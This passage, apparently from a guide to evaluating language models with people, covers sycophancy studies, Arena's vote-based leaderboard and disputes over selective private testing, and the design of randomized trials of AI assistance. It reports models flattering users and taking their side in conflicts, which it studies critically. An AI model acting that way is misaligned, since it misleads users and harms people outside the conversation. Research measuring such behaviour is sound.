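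The opposing view is that people may not endorse on reflection what pleases them in the moment. Cheng and colleagues report that participants often described the sycophantic models as "objective" or "fair". Someone who prefers a model because it seems impartial might well change their mind on learning that it had been set up to take their side. But someone who chose a model because it made them feel understood, as many of Ibrahim and colleagues' participants did, could still want to talk to it after learning the same thing.

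Naveed and Fain cite a survey in which people named truthfulness more often than any other value they wanted from AI. That is some evidence about what people endorse, but it isn't clear that a general survey answer should count for more than a choice made during a real conversation, since people can sincerely want the truth in general and still want comfort at a particular moment.

These experiments collected ratings soon after the conversations, so they don't show how often people would take back their ratings on reflection. A more direct test would be to show people the model's instructions and what a neutral model would have told them, then ask them to rate the original model again. Some effects may also take weeks to appear, as a later section discusses.

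Even a preference that survives reflection doesn't show whether a system treats other people well. Cheng and colleagues had participants write to the other person in the conflict. 75% of those who had received the disapproving advice apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received the sycophantic advice. Part of the harm from sycophantic advice falls on the person who was owed an apology, and that person doesn't rate the model.

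Users' preferences should decide whether a system is enjoyable or comforting, and whether it leaves people feeling that their work is their own, even if experts would prefer a different system. Those preferences shouldn't decide whether the system's advice is accurate or whether it treats people outside the conversation fairly.

### Reporting quality and preference separately

An evaluator might be tempted to combine the two in a weighted score:

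S = w · Q + (1 − w) · P

An evaluator can score each version as wQ + (1 − w)P, where Q is quality and P is preference, both on a scale from 0 to 1, and w is the weight given to quality. In Naveed and Fain's study, the objective version beat the default by 0.223 on accuracy under pressure but trailed by 0.64 points on satisfaction, which was rated from 1 to 5, so the gap is 0.64/4 = 0.16 on the 0-to-1 scale. The objective version wins if 0.223w > 0.16(1 − w), or w is above about 0.42. An evaluator who chose equal weights would recommend the objective version, one who chose w = 0.4 would recommend the default, and more data wouldn't show which weight was right.

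PARADISE doesn't solve this problem, because it takes its weights from users' satisfaction. If users are more satisfied with models that give in to them, the method could even give accuracy a negative weight.

It is better to report the scores side by side, as in the table above, and to decide before collecting data what each one is for. If preference is a goal, the evaluator can set a minimum for quality and then choose among the systems that meet it by preference. If preference is a stand-in for quality, the evaluator should check the ratings against a direct measure of quality on at least a sample of conversations. The same precaution applies to rankings based on users' votes, which the next section covers.

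The report should also list sycophancy separately, since neither accuracy on neutral questions nor satisfaction reveals it. All four of Naveed and Fain's model versions scored between 53% and 54% on a knowledge test in which nobody argued with them.

One way to measure sycophancy is to ask users about it directly. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) covers uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. People rated highly sycophantic chatbots 2.32 standard deviations higher on it than less sycophantic ones. That is a very large difference, but the researchers designed the chatbots to differ, and real products may be much harder to tell apart.

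Sycophancy can also be measured without participants. Naveed and Fain described 1,591 conflicts to each model twice, once from each side, and counted how often it told both people that they weren't at fault. The objective version did so in 19% of cases, the default in 25% and the strongly sycophantic version in 63%. The right figure isn't zero, because sometimes nobody is at fault, but a sharp rise from one version of a model to the next would be a good reason to read some conversations before releasing the new version.

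## Ranking models by users' votes

An evaluator can show people replies from two models and ask which is better. Each answer, a choice of one model or a tie, is called a pairwise vote. Voting avoids a problem with rating scales, which is that people use them differently, so one person's 4 out of 5 may be another's 3. But votes on many pairs are hard to combine, because some models face stronger opponents than others and many pairs are never compared.

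### From votes to strengths

The usual solution is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952. It gives each language model i a strength a_i, and the chance that i beats j depends only on the gap between their strengths:

P(i beats j) = 1/(1 + exp(−(a_i − a_j)))

Suppose 100 people compare models A and B, and 64 of them prefer A. The gap a_A − a_B is the natural logarithm of A's odds of winning, ln(64/36) = 0.575. Putting that gap back into the formula gives 1/(1 + e^(−0.575)) = 0.64, which matches A's win rate in the votes.

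The method becomes useful when there is a third model. If B beats C in 60 votes out of 100, the gap between them is ln(60/40) = 0.405. Users have never compared A with C, but the gap between them should be 0.575 + 0.405 = 0.98, so A should beat C about 73% of the time. With hundreds of models, software finds the strengths that best fit all the votes.

Leaderboards often multiply the gaps by 400/ln(10), or about 174, to put them on the scale used for chess ratings. On that scale, A leads B by 100 points. The standard error of a gap based on w wins and l losses is √(1/w + 1/l), which is 0.21 in this example, or 36 points. So even after 100 votes, A's true lead could be from about 30 to 170 points.

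### Adding ties

The basic formula has no room for ties. A common extension, due to Davidson, adds a number ν (nu) for how readily people call a tie. If d is the gap a_A − a_B, then:

- P(A wins) = e^(d/2)/Z
- P(tie) = ν/Z
- P(B wins) = e^(−d/2)/Z

where Z = e^(d/2) + e^(−d/2) + ν, so that the three chances add up to 1.

Suppose A wins 48 votes, B wins 27 and 25 are ties. The odds among the decisive votes are 48/27, the same as 64/36, so d is still 0.575. Then e^(d/2) = 1.333 and e^(−d/2) = 0.75, and a tie rate of 25% requires ν = 0.694. With the same ν, two equally strong models would tie 26% of the time, and two with a gap of 2 would tie 18% of the time.

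A simpler method counts each tie as half a win for both models. A then has 60.5 wins to B's 39.5, and its lead falls from 100 points to 74. Two leaderboards could therefore show different gaps from the same votes, so an evaluator should check how each one counts ties before comparing their scores.

### Chatbot Arena in 2026

The best-known ranking of this kind began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at UC Berkeley. It later became LMArena, then Arena in January 2026, when it reported more than 5 million monthly users in 150 countries.

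According to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, a user types a prompt, reads replies from two anonymous models and votes for one before learning which models they were. Users can send follow-up prompts to the same two models before voting. They can also choose two models by name, but LMArena didn't count those votes in its public ranking, presumably because people might vote based on brand.

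Each vote is a first-person judgement of preference. Anyone who visits the site can vote, and voters judge the models on whatever they ask. Nobody checks whether the reply they chose was correct.

On 22 November 2026, Arena's text leaderboard had 9,241,799 votes on 427 models. The top model, Gemini 4 Carbon, had 1,527 points. The table converts some of that day's scores into win rates for Gemini 4 Carbon.

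| Opponent | Score | Gap | Expected win rate for Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (2nd) | 1,520 | 7 | 51% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 (15th) | 1,493 | 34 | 55% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1,436 | 91 | 63% |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 1,305 | 222 | 78% |

A 7-point lead is very small, equivalent to a win rate of about 51%. An evaluator using only votes between those two models would need almost 10,000 to distinguish that rate from 50%. Even Granite 4.1 8B, a small, cheap model, should win more than a fifth of its battles against the leader.

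Arena also adjusts the scores for things that sway voters. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, it has turned 10% of ordinary chats on the site into battles since March 2026, and in May it began to count those votes. The votes showed a bias towards the model on the left. To correct a bias like this, an evaluator can add a term to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(i beats j) = 1/(1 + exp(−(a_i − a_j + b·x)))

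Here x is 1 if model i is on the left and −1 if it is on the right, and the software estimates b along with the strengths. As a made-up example, if the left-hand model won 53% of battles between equally strong models, b would be ln(53/47) = 0.12, or 21 points, which is three times the top model's lead. Arena uses the same approach for "style control", which adjusts for features such as a reply's length and formatting. The adjustment makes sense if long replies win votes without being more useful, but it can remove a real advantage, since some users need a long answer or a clear layout.

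Arena no longer relies only on votes. In June 2026 it launched a ranking of agents based on signals such as file downloads, retries and expressions of disapproval. One of these signals, steerability, at first measured only whether a model fixed a mistake right after the user corrected it. This gave models that made more mistakes more chances to score well, and gave no credit to a model that got everything right the first time. Other measures of error recovery could easily have the same flaw. In September, Arena changed the score to cover every turn it could judge.

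Arena's paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualized revenue by June, according to Constantin (2026) in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*. An October funding round valued the company at $3.1 billion (*AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B*, 2026). Arena therefore has a strong interest in being trusted, but it may also have an interest in pleasing the companies whose models it ranks.

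### Private tests and the best of many scores

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) is the most detailed criticism of the platform. It examines data on 2 million battles and 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, a company whose models compete on the leaderboard. They began the study after noticing that users were seeing one of Cohere's models less often than some rivals.

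Singh and colleagues object mainly to private testing. Companies could enter unreleased models under code names, see how they scored, and publish only the score of the one they released. The researchers counted 27 private models from Meta in the period before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google.

Publishing only the best of several models' scores raises the published score even if the models are identical. Each score is an estimate with some random error, and the highest tends to be one that is too high by chance. If the standard error is σ, the higher of two identical models' scores will be 0.56σ too high on average, and the highest of 27 will be about 2σ too high.

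To test this on the real platform, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of their model Aya-Vision-8B. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the two confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is statistical noise. That is correct but doesn't answer the complaint, because a company that can choose between noisy scores will choose the higher one. The intervals' margins of about 21 points imply a standard deviation of about 11 points, so publishing the better of two scores would add about 6 points on average, and publishing the best of 27 would add about 21.

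The two sides disagree more about the size of the effect. From a simulation, Singh and colleagues put the benefit at about 50 points for 20 models in one part of their paper and about 100 points for 10 models in another. Arena objects that these figures depend on how much the simulated models varied, which the researchers chose. Arena estimates a benefit of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. That is plausible if the random error in a model's score has a standard deviation (σ) of about 5 points, since the best of 50 identical models scores on average about 2.25σ, or 11 points, too high.

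Arena also points out that the error shrinks as new votes come in after the release. An error of 11 points after 3,000 votes would fall to about 5.5 after 3,000 more. Since September 2025, Arena has put a "preliminary" label on the score of any model it first tested anonymously, until enough new votes arrive.

New votes don't remove the advantage a company gains by choosing among models that really differ. Two versions of another Cohere model, Aya-Vision-32B, scored 1,059 and 1,097, and at least some of that gap is probably real. Arena sees this selection as a benefit because it helps companies find their best models. But the version that Arena's voters like best may be the one that flatters them most, as with the GPT-4o update of April 2025. Singh and colleagues therefore want Arena to publish every private score and limit how many private models a company can test at once, for example to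 three.

Arena denies that it gives big companies special treatment. It says that its policy on testing unreleased models has been public since March 2024, that any company can submit as many models as capacity allows, and that it tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in early 2025. Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic laboratories, so a rule open to everyone may still mostly benefit companies that know about it and have many versions to test.

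### Unequal exposure on the leaderboard

Singh and colleagues also found that some models appeared much more often than others. On its busiest day, a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of battles, while the highest figure for Reka, a smaller company, was 3.3%. Arena says it shows the best models more often to give users a better experience. That is reasonable for a website people visit by choice, but it also gives the companies that make those models more prompts and votes, which they can use for training.

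Part of the disagreement about data is over definitions. Arena disputed a claim that open models got only 8.8% of the data, saying they got 40.9%. Singh and colleagues' published figures are 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for models that are only open-weight, which anyone can download but whose ingredients are not all public. These add up to 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

Singh and colleagues tested whether Arena data are useful for training by training versions of a model with different amounts of the data. They compared the versions on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 prompts from Arena, with a language model judging the replies. The win rate was 23.5% for the version trained without Arena data and 49.9% for the version whose training mixture was 70% Arena data. Arena objects that this isn't evidence about human votes. Singh and colleagues note that ArenaHard's ranking has a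 98.6% correlation with Arena's, but this may not hold for a model trained specifically on Arena data. The experiment shows that a company can train a model for this kind of prompt, but not how many places the model would gain on the leaderboard.

Uneven exposure can also affect the ranking. University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) describes a comparison of ranking methods in which Bradley-Terry was accurate only when comparisons were spread evenly across models. In theory, the method can handle uneven numbers by giving less certain scores to models with fewer votes, but it also needs chains of comparisons that link all the models. Singh and colleagues found that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. If old and new models were mostly compared within their own groups, few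 votes would link the two groups, and the gap between them would be poorly measured.

### HUMAINE and who gets to vote

More votes can't fix a ranking whose voters differ from the people who will use the model. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, by Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, introduces HUMAINE, a ranking meant to address this problem. All three work for Prolific, which supplies participants for studies, so they have a commercial interest in showing that carefully recruited participants are better than volunteers. They have released the data, so others can check the results.

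They recruited 23,404 people in the US and UK, grouped by age, ethnicity and political affiliation. Participants talked about a topic of their choice with two anonymous models side by side, for at least three turns. They then picked the better model, or a tie, on five questions:

- how well it did the task and reasoned;
- how well it communicated;
- how smoothly it adapted to the conversation;
- trust, ethics and safety;
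- which model was the overall winner.

Petrova and colleagues compared 28 models and weighted the results to match the census. They estimated a general strength for each model and an adjustment for each group of people. Suppose a model's adjustment is +0.3 for people under 35, 0 for people aged 35 to 55 and −0.3 for people over 55. If these groups make up 30%, 30% and 40% of adults, the model's overall adjustment for age is 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0 − 0.4 × 0.3 = −0.03. A sample made up mostly of young people would overrate this model.

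Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. These models are now old, and by November 2026 Gemini 2.5 Pro was 95th on Arena. The differences between groups of voters are probably of more lasting interest. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.3 for ethnic groups and 1.5 for political groups. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. Among Britons in the same age groups, it came second and tenth.

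Some of this movement must be chance, because many of the lower-ranked models were too close in strength to separate, and a tiny change can move such a model several places. But the age groups had about as many comparisons as the other groups, so chance alone probably doesn't explain why age mattered most.

A model's position can also differ greatly between two vote rankings. In HUMAINE, Magistral Medium was about level with Grok 3 and Grok 4. On Arena in November 2026, those two models were 158th and 160th, and Magistral Medium was 293rd. The two rankings differ in their voters, topics and conversation lengths, so it's hard to tell which of these explains the gap.

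People called a tie 10% of the time when choosing the overall winner, but 65% of the time when judging trust, ethics and safety. The models may have been about equally safe, but most conversations also gave people little to judge. More than 70% were requests for information, and asking two models for a recipe, for example, will rarely show which one gives dangerous advice. Petrova and colleagues suggest designing conversations to raise such issues, which seems better than collecting more votes on ordinary requests.

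### One message sent to two models

HUMAINE sends each of a participant's messages to both models. Petrova and colleagues chose this because separate conversations can diverge. If one model gives a short answer and the other a long tutorial, people will ask them different follow-up questions, and their preference between the models may then partly reflect the difference in questions.

A drawback of sending the same messages to both models is that, after the first message, neither conversation unfolds as it would have alone. Suppose someone asks for a dinner recipe. Model A asks how many people are coming and whether any are vegetarian, while model B gives a recipe for chicken in cream. If the person replies that one guest is vegetarian, B also gets this answer and can correct its recipe, so it benefits from a question it didn't ask. If the person instead asks B how to replace the cream, A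 gets a question about a dish it never suggested, and its reply may seem confused.

The design could therefore hide how well a model learns what the user left out, which is one of the most useful things it can do in a conversation. ChatBench suggests that users miss many right answers because of such omissions. The design could also make a model that asks questions look worse when the user ignores them and replies to its rival.

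The study is still interactive by Xuan and colleagues' definition, since participants write each message after reading both replies. But the next message a model receives depends partly on the other model's reply, which doesn't happen in ordinary use.

When Arena turned ordinary chats into battles, two competing models took over a conversation that an earlier model had begun. Arena found that a model had an advantage if it came from the same company as the earlier model, and now corrects for this. It doesn't report the reason. Perhaps users had chosen a company whose style they liked, or perhaps a model does better at continuing a conversation that resembles its own.

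An evaluator could measure how much shared follow-up messages distort the ranking by asking for a vote after the first reply and again at the end. The follow-up messages can't affect the first vote, because both models have seen only the opening message. If the ranking changes between the two votes, a smaller study with separate conversations could show whether the change comes from the models' skill in later turns or from the shared messages. Shared messages are probably harmless for a product that mostly answers single questions, but a tutor or a medical assistant has to ask good questions, so separate conversations are worth the loss of control.

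### How people test models for themselves

Many people try models on their own work instead of relying on a leaderboard. This is often called "vibe-testing". In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 volunteers about the practice and examined 40 public comparisons from blogs, forums, news articles and video reviews. Of the volunteers, 82% had tested models this way, and 86% had come across a model that felt very different from what its benchmark scores suggested. Nearly all of them were AI experts or other technical users recruited through social media, so the figures probably don't apply to the general public.

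Itzhak and colleagues define vibe-testing as testing in which users choose for themselves what to ask and how to judge the reply. Correctness was the most common standard, named by 92%, followed by clarity (59%) and fit with the person's way of working (41%). Two people can therefore disagree about a model even if they agree on which answers are right.

They then tested whether these choices could change which model wins. They rewrote coding problems to suit four imaginary users, and language models judged the replies from each user's point of view. For a beginner, GPT-5.1 won 3% of comparisons with the much smaller GPT-OSS-20B on the original problems and 77% on the rewritten ones. When they reworded the problems without tailoring them to the user, GPT-5.1 won 6%, so the increase came from the tailoring rather than the rewording.

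No real beginners took part, however, and the judges included both of the competing models. GPT-5.1 also wrote some of the tailored prompts, which may have given it an advantage. The experiment shows that a preference can depend heavily on the prompt, but measuring how often this happens would require votes from real users.

People who test models for themselves can easily make their results more reliable by choosing the tasks before seeing any replies and asking someone else to hide the models' names and shuffle the order. With 20 comparisons and no ties, one model has to win at least 15 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. A test that small can't detect differences of a few percentage points, like those between the top models on Arena, but it can find a model that is clearly better for one person's work.

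### What a vote ranking can establish

With enough votes, a ranking can show which models a group of voters prefers for the things they ask about, and roughly how often. Rank alone is a poor guide to these preferences, because the scores of 15 models can fall within 34 points. Arena now publishes the best and worst rank each model could have, given the uncertainty in the scores. Buyers can use this range to avoid paying more for a higher-ranked model that voters may not prefer.

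A ranking can't show that any model is good enough. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the differences between models' scores, so if every model got worse by the same amount, the scores would stay the same. A single score for each model also hides disagreement between voters. If half of them always prefer A and the other half always prefer B, the two models get equal scores, although neither group thinks they are equal.

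A small gap in scores does not show that two models are about equally capable. Claude Opus 4.6, which joined Arena in February 2026, scored one point higher in November than Claude Fable 5.2, a newer and more expensive model from the same company. The newer model may be much better at hard problems that few voters ask about, or whose answers few voters can check.

A vote ranking is most useful for making a shortlist. A buyer who needs a model for everyday chat, and whose users resemble the voters, could reasonably choose the cheapest model within a few points of the top. If the decision depends on accuracy or safety, or the users differ from the voters in age or in what they ask, the buyer should test the shortlisted models directly. Arena has released its ranking software, so an organization with enough users can collect their votes and produce its own ranking.

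## Recruiting participants and designing a fair comparison

If employees with a new chatbot get 53% of their tasks right, their employer can't tell whether the chatbot helped. The employees might have done as well without it, or with a cheaper one. The usual way to find out is a randomized controlled trial (RCT), in which researchers assign people to different conditions by chance and compare the results. People who work on AI policy often call these trials "human uplift studies". Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* that the name is a misnomer, because some trials find no improvement.

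### Choosing what to compare the model with

An evaluator should start with the comparison condition, because it determines what the trial can show.

| Comparison condition | What the trial can show | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| No tools | How much the model adds to what people already know | Few people work this way |
| The internet without AI | How much the model adds to ordinary searching | It is hard to keep AI out of the internet |
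| Whatever people use now | Whether it is worth adopting the new system | The answer changes as people's habits change |
| Another model | Which of the two models helps people more | Neither model may help at all |

A company that has already decided to buy a chatbot needs only the last comparison, while a government that wants to know whether AI gives novices dangerous skills needs one of the first three.

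The conditions should differ only in what the evaluator wants to test. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends giving the control group the same interface with the AI features turned off. Otherwise researchers could credit the model with a benefit that came from a clearer layout. That is good advice for testing a model, but a buyer choosing between whole systems should leave the interfaces, like the response delays, as they are.

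### What spoils a control group

Participants told not to use AI may use it anyway. They can also get AI help without asking for it, because search engines now put AI-written summaries above their results. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, the trial with laboratory novices, blocked all known AI tools for the control group, including these summaries, on both the devices and the network. Even so, 4 of the 76 people in that group later said they had occasionally used AI to help with the study. Excluding those four didn't change the conclusions, but others may have used AI without admitting it.

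Researchers have less control over online studies. In HALIE's quiz, the software warned workers when it detected that they had switched tabs, but it couldn't have detected them using a chatbot on a phone.

Secret use makes the model look less helpful than it is. If a share u of the AI group uses the model and a share c of the control group does too, and the model helps everyone equally, then:

observed difference = true effect × (u − c)

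Suppose using the model raises the success rate by 10 percentage points, but only 90% of the AI group use it and 30% of the control group secretly use it too. The observed difference is then 10 × (0.9 − 0.3) = 6 points. The number of participants needed is inversely proportional to the square of the difference, so the trial needs 1/0.6², or about 2.8, times as many people as it would if everyone followed their assignment.

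Dropping the people who broke the rules could leave an unusually able control group, because they may be the ones who found the tasks hardest. The guidelines recommend first comparing everyone by the group they were assigned to, whatever they did. As a check, the evaluator can then divide the observed difference by u − c, which gives 6/0.6 = 10 points here. This requires good records of who used what.

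People who know they are in the control group may also get discouraged, or work harder to prove they can manage alone. Between the second and eighth weeks of the biology trial, people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while people with AI became less convinced that it had. The two groups reported similar effort and frustration throughout, so the trial gives no clear sign that disappointment affected the result. Promising the control group access to the model afterwards, as the guidelines suggest for ethical reasons, might also reduce resentment.

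### Why METR changed its developer study

Some people now refuse to be in a control group. In 2025, METR found that experienced developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. That August, it began a second trial with newer tools, 57 developers (ten of them from the first trial), and more than 800 tasks. As before, developers described each task before it was randomly assigned to be done with or without access to AI.

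In February 2026, METR announced that the results were unreliable. The returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI (margin of error: 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took an estimated 4% less (15% less to 9% more). METR thinks the real savings were probably larger, because the trial was missing the developers and tasks that benefited most from AI.

Some developers declined to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. Another didn't finish any of the tasks where AI was forbidden.

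Suppose, for example, that a developer's tasks would all take equally long without AI, and that AI saves 50% of the time on a third of them and 10% on the rest. The average saving is (50 + 10 + 10)/3, or about 23%. If the developer submits only the tasks where AI helps less, the trial will find a saving of 10%, however many of those tasks it includes.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put some people off, so the refusals don't only reflect how much developers value AI. Some developers ran several AI agents at once and worked on something else while they waited, which made it hard to report how long any one task took.

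METR is considering six other approaches:

- shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay;
- fixed tasks chosen by the researchers;
- assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing;
- records of how developers use AI in their ordinary work;
- better questionnaires;
- tests of AI agents working alone.

Fixed tasks would stop developers from holding back the tasks AI is best at, but would be less like their real work. Assigning each developer to work either with or without AI for the whole study would make refusals more common, since half would have to give up AI completely. The last three approaches don't require anyone to give up AI, but they can't directly measure how long the same work would have taken without it. A short, well-paid session with fixed tasks is probably the best choice for an evaluator who needs a reasonably reliable figure soon, because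 someone who wouldn't give up AI for months might do so for an afternoon.

Another option is to drop the group without AI. *Cyborg evals*, an essay that cites METR's difficulties, proposes comparing people who use the current generation of models with people who use the next. Participants should be much more willing to join such a study, and it answers the question most buyers have. But such a study can't show how much AI helps in total, and successive models may differ so little that it needs a very large sample.

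### Assigning people to conditions

Random assignment makes groups similar on average, but in a small study they can still differ by chance. If 10 of 40 participants are heavy AI users, at least eight of them will end up in the same group about 6% of the time. The guidelines therefore recommend measuring people's expertise and experience with AI beforehand. In studies with fewer than 500 people, the evaluator should randomize separately within each level of experience.

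When colleagues share prompts or results, help given to one participant can reach another in a different condition. The evaluator can avoid this by assigning everyone on a team to the same condition, but the study then needs more people because members of a team tend to have similar results.

The evaluator also has to decide whether each participant will try one condition (a between-subjects design) or several (a within-subjects design). A within-subjects design removes much of the noise caused by differences in participants' ability. If r is the correlation between a person's results in two conditions, a within-subjects comparison of those conditions needs (1 − r)/2 times as many people as a between-subjects comparison of the same precision. With r = 0.5, that is a quarter as many people. Each person does twice as much work, so the total working time is halved.

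Sessions get longer when each person tries more conditions. Lee and colleagues calculated that having each person try all four models would have turned a 30-minute summarization session, with ten summaries, into a two-hour session with forty. They considered this too much work and mostly gave people one model each. Either design would take 40 hours of participants' time to produce 800 summaries, with 80 people working for half an hour or 20 people working for two hours. But people get tired in longer sessions, and those who leave halfway may differ from those who stay.

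Lee and colleagues didn't follow either design strictly, since quiz-takers used only one model but also answered half the questions alone.

### Order, novelty and learning

When people use several models, the later ones benefit from their practice and suffer from their tiredness. Evaluators usually deal with this by varying the order. Four models have 24 possible orders, but these four are enough to put each model once in every position and once directly after each of the others:

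| Group | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | D | C |
| 2 | B | C | A | D |
| 3 | C | D | B | A |
| 4 | D | A | C | B |

The tasks have to rotate too, because nobody can answer the same question afresh four times.

Varying the order of the models doesn't help if people learn more from one model than from another. Davinci's users in HALIE learned to type unfinished sentences instead of questions. If they had then moved to TextDavinci, they might have kept an unnecessary habit, while people moving the other way would have started with questions that Davinci handled badly. An evaluator can check for this by comparing only the first model each person used, though that comparison is noisier.

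People may also try harder at first because a tool is new, which Lee and colleagues call the novelty effect. This can inflate every model's results in a short study, and it particularly affects comparisons with a control group, whose tools are familiar.

A within-subjects study also requires the evaluator to choose all the models in advance. Adding a model later is easier in a between-subjects study, but the new model's users should take part at the same time as a new group using one of the old models. Otherwise, any difference between the new and old models could be due to the later participants having more experience with AI.

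### How many people to recruit

Suppose people succeed at a task 43% of the time with the old system, and the evaluator wants to be able to detect a rise to 53%. Two more choices determine the sample size. The significance level is the risk of a false alarm when the systems are really equal, and researchers usually set it at 5%. Power is the chance of detecting the rise if it is real, usually 80%. If each person attempts the task once, the number needed in each group is about:

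n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₂ − p₁)²

Here 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for 5% significance and 80% power, and p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates.

n = 7.85 × (0.245 + 0.249)/0.10² ≈ 390

The evaluator therefore needs about 780 people in total. Detecting a rise of 5 points instead of 10 would take about 1,550 people per group, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the required sample size.

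Many trials are far smaller. Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had run trials of AI assistance, and the studies they discussed had a median of 110 participants. A trial with two groups of 55 and one attempt per person has an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 43% to about 69%. It would miss most of the smaller improvements that might still be useful.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends an even stricter standard for new claims about AI's effects, a significance level of 0.5% instead of 5%, because false alarms can set bad precedents in a young field. That raises the requirement in the example from 390 people per group to about 660. With only 390 per group, an evaluator would have a 50% chance of detecting the 10-point rise at the stricter level. The 0.5% level seems a poor default for trials meant to reveal a danger, where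 missing a real effect may be worse than a false alarm. The guidelines also recommend reporting the size of the effect and its margin of error, which matters more than either threshold.

Testing whether a model helps novices more than experts means comparing its effects on the two groups. According to the guidelines, this takes about four times as many people as detecting an overall effect. Most trials are too small for this comparison, so the evaluator should treat any difference they show between the groups as an idea to test again.

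### Several answers from one person

An evaluator cannot replace 390 people with 39 who each answer ten questions, because one person's answers tend to be more alike than those of ten strangers. Someone who is good at mathematics, for example, will tend to get most of the mathematics questions right.

If each person gives m answers and the correlation between any two of them is ρ (rho), the effective number of answers is:

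effective sample = total answers/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.2, 390 answers from 39 people are worth 390/(1 + 9 × 0.2), or about 139 independent answers. To match 390 independent answers, the evaluator needs about 109 people answering ten questions each. That is still far fewer than 390 people answering one question each, but one person's answers can never be worth more than 1/ρ independent answers, or five in this example, no matter how many questions that person answers.

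The same problem applies to questions. HALIE's quiz had only six per subject. Spreading 20 to 50 questions across participants will usually be more informative than asking everyone the same six.

### A trial with 153 novices

The biology trial was sensibly planned but went badly wrong because participants found the tasks harder than expected. All 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience and first received four hours of training in using language models. The researchers then randomly assigned 77 to use models along with the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants worked on five tasks for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in summer 2025. The people who assessed the results didn't know which group each result came from.

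The main outcome, chosen in advance, was completing a core set of three tasks. Four people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%). The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore consistent with models cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, and around 75 people per group would have been enough to detect that difference. But only nine people succeeded in total. By the formula above, detecting even a doubling of the control group's odds of success would take about 400 people per group.

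In a later analysis that combined all five tasks, the researchers estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an uncertainty range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it deserves less weight than the planned one. Overall, the evidence still favors a modest benefit over none and makes a very large average benefit from those models unlikely. It doesn't rule out a large benefit from the models of 2026.

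### Describing what people do instead of testing a hypothesis

In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) argue, by contrast, that statistical tests don't make sense in these studies because people's abilities and motivation vary too much and success is too hard to measure. They say researchers should instead describe in detail what people do with the AI and where they go wrong.

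Their own pilot had ten participants, all employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory. Five had OpenAI's o1 and the internet, and five had only the internet. Three of the five with o1 completed the work on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If o1 made no difference, the o1 group would still lead by at least that much about 26% of the time by chance.

Watching people revealed problems that the counts couldn't. In an early version of the study, a model that could process video repeatedly gave people instructions to press a red button on equipment that had none. People also found the voice and video distracting and mostly went back to text. A developer could act on either finding without knowing whether the AI had helped on average.

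Testing is still meaningful when people vary, but researchers need to recruit more of them and assign them randomly. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest a treatment group of about 1/q people, where q is the chance that someone determined to misuse the AI would give up after a failed attempt. If q is 1%, the group would have 100 people, which they say is enough to see a success that happens about 1% of the time. But with 100 people, the chance of seeing at least one such success is only 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). For a 95% chance, researchers would need about 300 people.

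Their staff also helped participants who got stuck. This is a good way to observe the later steps, but it makes the groups harder to compare.

The biology trial combined the two approaches by recording 22 intermediate steps as well as final success. On 21 of those steps, more people completed the step in the AI group than in the comparison group. These results aren't independent, because someone who completes a late step must have completed the earlier ones, but they give a fuller picture than the nine final successes. Ten people are enough to find out what can go wrong and to improve the tasks, but a claim that AI does or doesn't help people needs a larger comparison.

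### Whom to recruit and what to pay them

Most of the trials that Paskov and colleagues examined recruited people who were easy to reach, for instance through partner organizations or social media. Lee and colleagues used crowd workers and warn that these workers may have had unusually similar skills and different incentives from ordinary users. People described as novices can also differ in background. In the biology trial, 81% of participants were undergraduates and half were from biology-related fields, so they may have learned faster than most people with equally little laboratory experience.

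The guidelines recommend defining participants by their knowledge of the subject and their experience with AI. A hospital testing an assistant for nurses should recruit nurses, including some who rarely use chatbots, even if students would cost less to recruit.

Training everyone to use the model reduces differences in experience, but the trial then shows what people can do after training. That is useful to an employer who will provide the training, but a developer releasing a chatbot to the public should leave most participants untrained. Any training should go to both groups, as in the biology trial, so that nobody mistakes its effect for the model's.

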